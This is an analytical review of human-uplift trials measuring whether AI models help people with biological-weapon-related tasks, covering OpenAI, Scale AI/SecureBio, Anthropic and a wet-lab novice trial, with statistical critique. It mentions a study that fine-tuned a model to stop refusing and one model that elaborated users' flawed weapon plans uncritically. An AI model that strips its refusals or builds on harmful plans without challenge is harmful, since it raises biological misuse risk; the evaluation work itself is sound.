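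OpenAI's answer is no, but that answer depends on how many comparisons one thinks the analysis should account for. OpenAI made 50 comparisons, testing each of its five measures separately for each task and cohort. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests each one needs a p-value below 0.005. After the correction, none of the differences was significant.

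However, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. It doesn't give the p-value or make clear whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

Marcus argues that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He thinks it is meant for researchers who test many things without a clear hypothesis and report whatever turns up, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He concludes that the analysis, probably by accident, hid a result that should have worried people.

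Marcus is right that the correction is too strict for asking whether GPT-4 helps overall, which a single test of total accuracy can answer. The correction suits someone who wants to know which particular tasks GPT-4 helps with. But a single test can go uncorrected only if researchers choose it before they see the data. OpenAI had five measures and two cohorts, and it doesn't report having named total accuracy as the main outcome in advance. Choosing total accuracy afterwards because it showed a gain would bring back the problem the correction was meant to prevent. Still, accuracy is the natural measure to choose, and the footnote makes it more likely than not that the gain was real. Marcus's proposal, a larger study of experts with one test announced beforehand, would meet both objections.

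Marcus also points out that the experts' results favoured GPT-4 on all five tasks, which would have a 1-in-32 chance of happening if each task were a coin toss. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, they would have raised its scores on every task. His complaint that OpenAI did not name its statistical test is mistaken, at least for the published appendix, which describes one-sided t-tests and a second method that gave the same result.

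OpenAI shares some of his doubts about significance testing. It designed the study as a "tripwire", an early warning that a model needs closer attention, and argues that a missed danger may therefore do far more harm than a false alarm. After a false alarm, the company would run more tests or add unnecessary safeguards, but if it misses a real effect, it may release a model that helps someone make a weapon. Standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, and the Bonferroni correction guards against them even more strictly, which makes real effects easier to miss.

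With 25 people in each arm, an uncorrected one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). After correcting for ten tests, the difference must be almost 1.0 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected, and restoring an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference would take nearly twice as many participants. OpenAI says the study could detect only very large effects.

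This also makes it hard to defend OpenAI's headline finding that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". As in RAND's study, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the effect is small. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88, the upper end of the confidence interval could reach about 1.9 points. OpenAI also admits it doesn't know how large a gain would be dangerous.

Later reviews have mostly repeated the corrected result. Peppin and colleagues report no statistically significant uplift, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a mild, non-significant uplift at most. Walsh does describe the dispute, but writes that the results would have been significant without the correction, whereas OpenAI's footnote says this only about total accuracy.

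### Nobody could put the five answers together

For safety, Gryphon and OpenAI based each task on a different biological agent and a different process, so that no participant would learn how to make any particular weapon from beginning to end. Even someone who scored 10 on all five tasks would have had five unrelated pieces of information rather than a complete plan. Walsh describes the study as testing a single threat scenario, which doesn't fit OpenAI's account.

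OpenAI's participants started every task from scratch, so they never had to build on an earlier answer, either their own or GPT-4's. The study therefore couldn't measure how well people join the stages together. In a real plan, a decision at one stage limits the options at the next, and a mistake may show up only when two parts don't fit together. RAND's teams faced this problem because each wrote one continuous plan.

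The participants also did no laboratory work. OpenAI says that information alone isn't enough to create a biological threat, and suggests that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise is more likely to hold people back. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a follow-up with OpenAI in which experts would carry out a safe laboratory procedure and troubleshoot it with GPT-4o's help. A small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), later tried something similar with complete beginners and a newer OpenAI model.

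### What could GPT-4 have done alone?

OpenAI used human participants partly because it expected them to improve on the model's work. People can adjust their prompts, correct a model's mistakes and ask follow-up questions, so testing the model alone might underestimate the danger. But the study didn't include any answers written by GPT-4 alone, so a participant with a high score in the GPT-4 arm could have either fixed a poor answer or copied a good one. The participant could also have made a better answer slightly worse, as the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues often seem to have done with later models.

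OpenAI has since tested models alone on similar questions. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to stop refusing and to do better at biology. The trained model beat the human expert baseline on a set of written questions named after Gryphon. But it remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that skill. A user would have to find any errors the model missed in a protocol it wrote, and few beginners could.

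The 2024 scores are a poor guide to what people could write with a model today, because models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. OpenAI now has a "High" category for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT Agent as High, and the company's *GPT-5* system card treats the main reasoning model the same way. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this newer OpenAI model scored higher than any human expert on each of its tests of biological knowledge.

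## With stronger models, do people complete written biology tasks?

People with models from 2025 did far better on written biology tasks than people with only the internet. OpenAI's 2024 study could not establish such an advantage for GPT-4. Many people with the 2025 models still fell far short of completing the tasks. Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave novices hard questions with known answers, and those with models got about five in six wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had people write long plans and laboratory protocols, and graders kept finding errors that would each have ruined the attempt.

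### Most answers were still wrong

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices for the Scale AI and SecureBio study. Ten had backgrounds such as English, film or psychology and worked on written questions for two months, alternating between the model arm and the internet arm with each question. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each typically did one long task in one arm. Time limits across the eight task sets ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the model arm could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

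Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the number of right answers per wrong answer, which makes any gain look bigger than a ratio of percentages would.

Strict marking partly explains why the scores were so low. In several of the sets, people had to pick out every true statement from a list and no false ones, so someone who misjudged one statement out of ten got nothing. These scores are therefore closer to completion than to partial credit, although each task is tiny compared with a weapons plan. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many changes each wrong answer needed, and the wrong answers from people with models needed fewer. So on these tasks, people with models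 made more partial progress and also got more answers completely right.

On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. They averaged 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory work, compared with 22% for the experts and 5% for novices without models. On a test about handling human pathogens the figures were 41%, 31% and 10%. The experts stayed ahead on molecular biology techniques, with 33% to the novices' 25%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the novices' lead may owe something to the extra time. (It can't owe everything to it, since novices without models had the same extra time and did badly.)

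The results varied even more on the coding tasks. On one, people with models averaged 78% and people without them averaged 17%. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero.

### What did the person add?

Zhang and colleagues also gave the questions to the models alone, which allows a rough test of whether people improved on the models' work.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
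| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) |

People did much worse than the models on the first two sets. But this doesn't mean that they never corrected a model's mistake, because a score combines two things:

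people's score = model's score + answers people put right − answers people spoiled

On MBCT, the models alone would get about 49 of every 100 questions right and the people about 25, so people spoiled about 24 more answers than they corrected. They may have spoiled 24 and corrected none, or spoiled 40 and corrected 16, which would mean they completed nearly a third of the 51 questions the model failed. The averages fit both cases, and only a question-by-question comparison of what people did where the model alone was wrong could show which happened.

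On HPCT, people matched the average model, a weaker result than matching the best one. Humanity's Last Exam is the only set in the table where people clearly beat the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human judgment helps most on open-ended questions, but the evidence for this is thin. The set had only 18 questions, and a score of 0.278 is equivalent to five right answers. With three, people would have scored below the best model. A few participants also found questions from the set posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. People had up to four hours, a search engine and several models to consult, so they might have improved on one model's answer by asking another.

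The comparison on the first two sets is also a little unfair to the participants. They could not know in advance which model would do best on a given set, and they spread their questions among many models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular, received only a third of the messages. Some of the gap may therefore come from people consulting a weaker model rather than rejecting a right answer. Refusals probably explain little of the gap, since about 90% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

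### How people lose right answers

About 83% of participants with access to models tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking can lower a score if the person can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Overruling a model helps only when the person's answer is more likely to be right than the one it replaces. Suppose a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right, and a novice who distrusts it replaces 40 of its answers with their own, which are right a tenth of the time. If the novice can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong, about 20 of those 40 were already right. The novice loses 20 right answers and gains 4, so the score drops from 50 to 34. An expert who replaced 40 wrong answers would raise the score to 54, even with the same success rate.

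Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and suggest that people fell short of the models alone partly because they relied on them too little. This makes sense on tests where the models are usually better than the user, though people who deferred more may also have differed in other ways. Deferring would be bad advice for someone whose plan has a fatal error, because they need to disagree with the model about that error to fix it.

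Overconfidence makes this harder. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with models scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%. Participants could stop once they felt they were making no progress, and somebody who is certain of a wrong answer has little reason to continue.

There is some evidence that people and models fix errors together. In an automated analysis of what participants wrote, having models made the correction of major errors an estimated 37 percentage points more common. Zhang and colleagues think this may explain more of the gain than the models' explanations do. But the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points, and it is unclear how often people corrected the model rather than the other way around.

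Models have improved a lot since then. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test on its own, about twice the 28% that novices scored with the 2025 models. A novice using it would presumably score above 28% but, judging by the first two rows of the table, might well score below 57%.

### A long task on which models gave no advantage

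Most of these questions stand alone. The task most like an attack plan was a virology design exercise with six parts, which people did in order, taking up to 13 hours. Fifteen people attempted it. Those with models averaged 0.534 and those without averaged 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. People without models did better on three parts and worse on one.

Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they gave everyone the published paper that the task was based on. A model can help people find the right paper, but once both arms had it, the task was mostly a matter of reading it carefully. If they are right, the result is relevant to unfinished work more generally, because someone who takes over a half-finished plan also starts with much of the key material and has to work out the rest. Models didn't help people do that here. But a published paper is more trustworthy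 than a model's draft, and the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the scores. A study of fifteen people split between two arms could also easily miss a moderate gain.

People with models beat the average of the models working alone on this task, but this is very weak evidence that people finished what the models couldn't. Two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal counted as a zero. The models also had to find the literature for themselves. The instructions given to people accidentally left out something worth three of the ten marks on the last part, so the researchers marked people out of seven there and the models out of ten.

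### A plan can score 63% and still fail

In Anthropic's trials, participants produce one long piece of work. Graders score it and record whether it contains a critical failure. Anthropic publishes the results in its system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model.

In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving groups of 8 to 10 contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

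| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

People with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as people without it, but every participant's plan contained critical failures, so no group did better than the others at completing the task.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Because the internet-only group averaged 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it close enough that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

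This caution is reasonable even though nobody completed the task. A plan that scores 63% with a few fatal errors may be a much better starting point for a knowledgeable person than one that scores 25%. But the trial ended when participants handed in their plans, so it didn't test this.

Few other developers seem to have been running such trials at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a tally from July of that year, listed this trial for Anthropic and none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. A company with no trial listed may still have run one earlier, as OpenAI and Meta had both published trials of earlier models in 2024. OpenAI's 2024 study did not count critical failures, so it is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

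### Counting the errors that would ruin a protocol

Anthropic later reported a harder trial, in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the task and the marking scheme, which includes 18 possible critical failures.

| Model | People with the model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
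|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not given | not given | 0.40 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | not given | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.67 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | not given | 4.3 |

(Anthropic later gave slightly lower figures for Opus 4.5, a score of 0.61 and 5.6 failures.)

The comparison group in each trial had only the internet. People with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as their comparison group, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. People with Mythos Preview also wrote significantly better protocols than their comparison group, which had only six members.

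None of the 12 people with Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, the same as the best from the Opus 4.6 trial, and ten of the 12 had at least four. These individual results are more informative than the average, but the sample is small. If one in five such biologists could write a protocol without a critical failure, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the 12 did.

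The scores do not always track the number of critical failures. People with Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 scored almost the same, 0.50 and 0.52, but the Opus 4.6 protocols had nearly two fewer critical failures on average. The Opus 4.5 protocols earned two thirds of the marks despite averaging almost six critical failures. The marking scheme has 96 points, and a critical failure presumably loses only a few of them.

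Some of the improvement from one model to the next comes from differences between the trials. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the Opus 4 groups had two, and that the internet-only group did better in the longer trial. Dividing the scores by the ratios suggests that the internet-only average rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. The average with a model rose from 0.50 to 0.67, so more time or stronger participants could account for over a third of that gain. The fairest comparison in the table is between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, since both groups had three days. The average number of failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview.

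### What would a falling count show?

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic set a threshold of 4.5 critical failures, a quarter of the possible total. An average below that would be an important sign of growing capability. Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, a tenth of the total, in the Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026, after consulting experts. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which was below the old threshold but well above the new one.

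The new threshold, an average of 1.8 failures per protocol, is a better guide to completion than the old one, an average of 4.5. If each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and they happen independently, only about 1 protocol in 180 would have no failures at the old threshold, compared with about 1 in 7 at the new one. A group could therefore cross the old threshold even if almost nobody in it had finished.

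However, real failures are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Some steps are harder than others, and if everybody stumbles on the same few, the average is a poor guide to how many people finish:

| Average critical failures | Protocols with none, if all 18 are equally likely | Protocols with none, if everyone makes the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.07% | 0% |
| 4 | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 0% |
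| 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, better models could bring the average number of failures down from 6 to 1 without a single completion, and then one more improvement would let everyone finish. The Mythos Preview results look a bit more like this column than the middle one. The ten people with at least four failures averaged a little under five, so their counts were close together, as we would expect if nearly everyone failed several of the same steps. Twelve people are too few to be sure. But if nearly everyone did fail the same steps, the slow decline in the average is a poor guide to when people will start to finish, and it would help to know which failures remain.

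A lower count of fatal errors also matters to anyone who takes over the protocol. If a second biologist had an even chance of catching and fixing each fatal error, they would fully repair a protocol with six errors about 2% of the time, one with four about 6%, and one with two 25%. The fall from 6.6 to 4.3 errors could therefore make a difference to the next person, even though neither group completed anything. This assumes the remaining errors are no harder to catch than the ones removed. They may well be harder, because a model and a trained biologist have both missed them.

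Even a protocol with no critical failures would not prove that someone could carry it out. Anthropic stresses that carrying out a protocol remains difficult even if it gets a perfect score, because this kind of work is hard for experts. The marking scheme can also catch only failures its designers thought of.

### Did people improve on what Mythos Preview wrote alone?

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with research tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the people using the same model. The five protocols scored between the middle and the 83rd percentile of the human group.

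On average, then, PhD biologists with 16 hours to work did not remove any of the fatal errors that the model would have made without them. The groups were small, so the true difference could be one or two failures in either direction, but there is no sign that people routinely finished the model's work. The result resembles the MBCT and LAB-Bench scores, except that these participants were biologists and the gap was much smaller.

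The best protocol from a person had two critical failures, and the best from the model alone had three. This gap might only reflect the number of attempts, since there were 12 people and only five autonomous runs, and the best of 12 will usually beat the best of five even if both come from the same source. It might also mean a few people can improve on the model even though the typical person can't, and those few matter most for estimating danger. More runs of the model alone would have been an easy way to check.

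No participant in this trial started from a protocol that the model had written alone, so even a clear win for the participants would have been only indirect evidence that they could finish one.

### Who notices the errors?

In several trials, Anthropic has asked participants for something more open-ended than a known protocol. In a trial for Opus 4.6, Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with a model and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. The group with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic had said in advance that it would look for both a significant difference between the groups and some participants who fully succeeded, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan likely to succeed.

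Ten biologists using Mythos Preview had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic reports that specialists found technical gaps in even the best plans. Graders also noticed that the model developed participants' unworkable ideas in detail without questioning them. This is a bad failure if someone else has to finish the work, because the basic idea is wrong but everything that follows from it looks competent.

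In June 2026, Anthropic described a trial of Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and an expert user of language models. RAND had wanted a similar mix for its red cells in 2023. Anthropic's teams said the model helped them moderately or a lot with most stages, but testing found critical gaps in all their plans. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. The plans made with the model were plausible on paper but ran into problems of physics and scale that it couldn't solve.

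Neither this system card nor the one for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September gives an average number of critical failures, and neither lists the protocol trial among its tests. They do say more about who can repair the model's work. Experts working with Mythos 5 found that its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and that it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. They and the earlier experts who worked with Mythos Preview usually got further than the trial participants, and judged the scenarios they developed to be largely feasible. (They were rating their own scenarios, so this isn't as strong as a judgment from independent graders.)

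Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the difference to how people use the model. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught errors more often, while others carried them forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. A group of Anthropic's science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, produced plans that reviewers considered only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the protocols.

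Specialist knowledge may matter less for some tasks, though. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. When the company repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought they could not have completed the task without the model. The specialists' remaining advantage was in noticing details the model had not mentioned, such as the trade-off involved in several resistance genes acting on connected pathways.

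## Do novices who get further in the laboratory with a model also finish?

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices carried out the work instead of writing a plan for it, and the researchers recorded how far each one got. Those with models usually got further. They also finished the cell-growing task more often, but in the DNA assembly task they were ahead at every step except the last.

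Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to an arm with models and 76 to an arm with only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The network blocked AI tools for the internet arm, and only 4 of the 69 people in that arm who answered a question about AI use admitted using one.

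Participants had five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA (cloning), producing a virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, cloning and producing the virus were the core sequence. The researchers chose harmless stand-ins and made the tasks biologically unconnected, so nobody could combine them into a dangerous procedure.

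Participants were given only an objective for each task. They had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They were taught only safety and how to use language models. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which arm each sample came from.

### Which tasks did people finish?

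| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance. If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the models would appear about three quarters of the time (P = 0.759).

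Cell culture is the best evidence in the trial that models helped novices finish something. The difference in success rates between people with and without models just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). It was larger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). However, the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

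More people in the model arm produced the virus, but fewer of them also succeeded at cloning, so the model arm fell behind on the whole sequence. Nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture, so those who produced the virus needed only cloning to complete all three core tasks. In the model arm, 14 people produced the virus and 4 of them also succeeded at cloning, compared with 9 and 5 in the internet arm. These numbers are very small, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

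### From milestone to success

In cloning, participants reached the milestone by making one good copy of either of two target products, with a few errors allowed, and succeeded if they made perfect copies of both. In RNA measurement, they reached the milestone by calibrating the measurement correctly and succeeded if they also measured an unknown sample correctly. Hong and colleagues report how many people reached each milestone and how many succeeded, which is enough to calculate, for three of the tasks, what share of the people who reached the milestone also succeeded.

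| Task | Arm | Reached the milestone | Succeeded | Conditional completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | With models | 58 | 53 | 91% |
| Cell culture | Internet only | 49 | 42 | 86% |
| Cloning | With models | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Cloning | Internet only | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | With models | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Measuring RNA | Internet only | 7 | 5 | 71% |

In cell culture, nine more people reached the milestone with models than without, and eleven more succeeded, so there is no sign that the additional people were weaker and dropped out later. However, success in this task mostly meant repeating, to a higher standard, what people had already done once to reach the milestone, so by then they had learned most of what they needed.

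Cloning went the other way, with four more people reaching the milestone in the model arm than in the internet arm but two fewer succeeding. Weaker people reaching the milestone can't fully explain this, because if all four additional people had failed and the other 18 had finished at the internet arm's rate, there would still have been 14 successes instead of 12. The gap could easily be due to chance. If people in both arms were equally likely to finish after reaching the milestone, a gap at least this unlikely would appear about 19% of the time.

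Twice as many people reached the milestone in RNA measurement with a model as without one (14 versus 7), but only three more succeeded. We would expect this if some of the additional people lacked a skill needed for the final part, but with so few people, the pattern could also be due to chance.

For virus production, we cannot calculate what share of the people who reached the milestone went on to succeed. In the model arm, 14 people succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. This was possible because the milestone measured how many cells had taken up the new DNA, while the final test measured how much virus they made. A milestone can therefore be a poor guide to who is close to finishing, even when experts choose it in advance.

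### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

The 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked cover the last four tasks, starting in each with whether a participant attempted it at all. The model arm fell behind only at the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17, with the same exception.)

This is weaker evidence than 21 independent wins, because the steps within a task involve the same people, and anyone who never starts a task fails all of its steps. More people with models started the tasks, so an early lead could carry through most of the later steps even if the models gave no further help. The result also depends on which steps the researchers chose. For virus production, they replaced the original milestone with an easier one. The arms were about level on the original, at 13.0% with models and 13.2% without.

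The study estimated the overall effect on progress with ordinal regression, which compares the furthest step each person reached. It found an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. But the method assumes that a model changes the odds of getting past a step by the same factor at every step. In cloning, where the lead disappeared at the end, it averages the earlier gains with the final loss. The result is therefore good evidence that models helped people get further, but almost no evidence about whether people who got further were more likely to finish.

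A second analysis pooled successes and failures from all five tasks. It estimated that people with a model would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Its estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, even though fewer people in the model arm completed it (an observed ratio of 0.79).

The estimate changes direction because the analysis pools results across tasks. Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the gains in cell culture and virus production raise the estimate. Pooling is reasonable if models help to a similar degree with every task, but if they help people grow cells and mislead them about cloning, it makes them look more helpful for cloning than they were. Hong and colleagues also designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Its most useful result is the upper limit on the effect. Mid-2025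 models are unlikely to have more than roughly doubled or tripled novices' success on a typical task.

### Many people took a wrong plan to the bench

Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and a method for joining them. This was the task in which people with models asked for materials sooner but were no quicker to ask for the correct ones, even though it is desk work, which we might expect a language model to be good at.

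Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 people in the model arm who requested materials as having got the correct ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed, so the original count made it look as if most people failed because they lacked hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

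| Stage of the cloning task, model arm | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed, 31 had a plan that could not have succeeded however skilfully they carried it out. Among those with a workable plan, 12 of 29 succeeded, or 41%. The original count would give 12 of 56, or 21%.

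Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper limit on the success rate at the bench, since some people with bad plans might have failed there anyway. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more capable in general. The count uses only each person's last attempt, so someone who began with the right pieces, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones would count as a planning failure. The counts also cover only the model arm, so they don't show whether people without models chose any better.

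Even so, the reanalysis changes what we can conclude from the trial about completion. Many of these novices had a plan that looked complete but was wrong, and they didn't notice. A correct plan might have helped them finish, but more practice at the bench would not have.

### Did using the model more help?

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to analyze. The estimate is too uncertain to rule one out, since somewhat heavier users could have had anywhere from 0.7 to 2.7 times the odds of success. People who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

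Ability mattered more clearly. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Access to the models had a similar effect, multiplying the odds by about 1.8. Earlier experience of biology made no measurable difference, though few participants had much of it.

People in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to explain in text. Models could have helped by examining photographs, but 40% of the people with access to them never uploaded an image. Over the eight weeks, people using the models lost confidence in them, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

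### How much of a barrier is hands-on skill?

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill and judgment that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the lack of it a significant barrier for non-experts, and the trial's low completion rates seem to support this. But some tacit knowledge is much easier to acquire than the rest.

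In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue against relying on laboratory inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills.

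The cell culture results suggest that novices can learn basic laboratory skills without a mentor. Experts often cite cell culture as work that people must learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants in the internet arm managed it in eight weeks with neither a mentor nor a model. Hong and colleagues write that this success rate was much higher than they had anticipated, although their planning calculations had assumed 53%, almost exactly what they observed.

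The results for cloning and virus production are harder to interpret. Fewer than one in five people in either arm succeeded at either task. Much of the difficulty in cloning was in reading sequences and noticing a bad plan, which depend more on judgment than on manual skill. There is no similar analysis of why people failed at virus production.

The trial also did not require participants to obtain an equipped laboratory and supplies, or to join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. The virus they made is generally easier to produce than influenza. So even the few who completed the core sequence did not show that they could make something dangerous on their own.

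### Would more time or more people have changed the result?

Models may have helped people progress only until they reached a real barrier that kept them from finishing. Or models may have helped people finish, but the trial was too short, at eight weeks, and too small, with 153 participants, to show it.

The trial was too small for the success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet arm and 40% of the model arm to complete the core sequence. At the rates they saw, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They would have needed about 250 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

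The researchers also misjudged the effect on separate tasks. They expected models to raise success by 5 percentage points in cell culture, the smallest gain they predicted for any core task, and by 27 in cloning. Success with models was actually 14 points higher in cell culture, the largest gain for any core task, and 3 points lower in cloning.

More time might have helped some people finish. When the trial ended, 10 people in the model arm and 4 in the internet arm had reached the cloning milestone but had not finished. If half of each group had finished, the model arm would have led by 17 successes to 16 instead of trailing by two. If all of them had finished, it would have led by 22 to 18. That is still a modest gain, though others might have reached the milestone later. Participants could also work on several tasks at once, so some may have left cloning for another task.

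The low completion rates are more informative than the comparison between the arms. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result before it was known.

| Group | Predicted with models | Predicted with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 16% | 8% |
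| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

If the true completion rate with models had matched the median forecast of 27%, only about one trial in a million would have had four or fewer completions among 77 people. Even at the superforecasters' median of 16%, fewer than one trial in 200 would have. The trial is therefore strong evidence that few novices like these would complete the sequence in eight weeks with mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about whether the models made completion somewhat more or less likely, since the interval for the ratio between the arms runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

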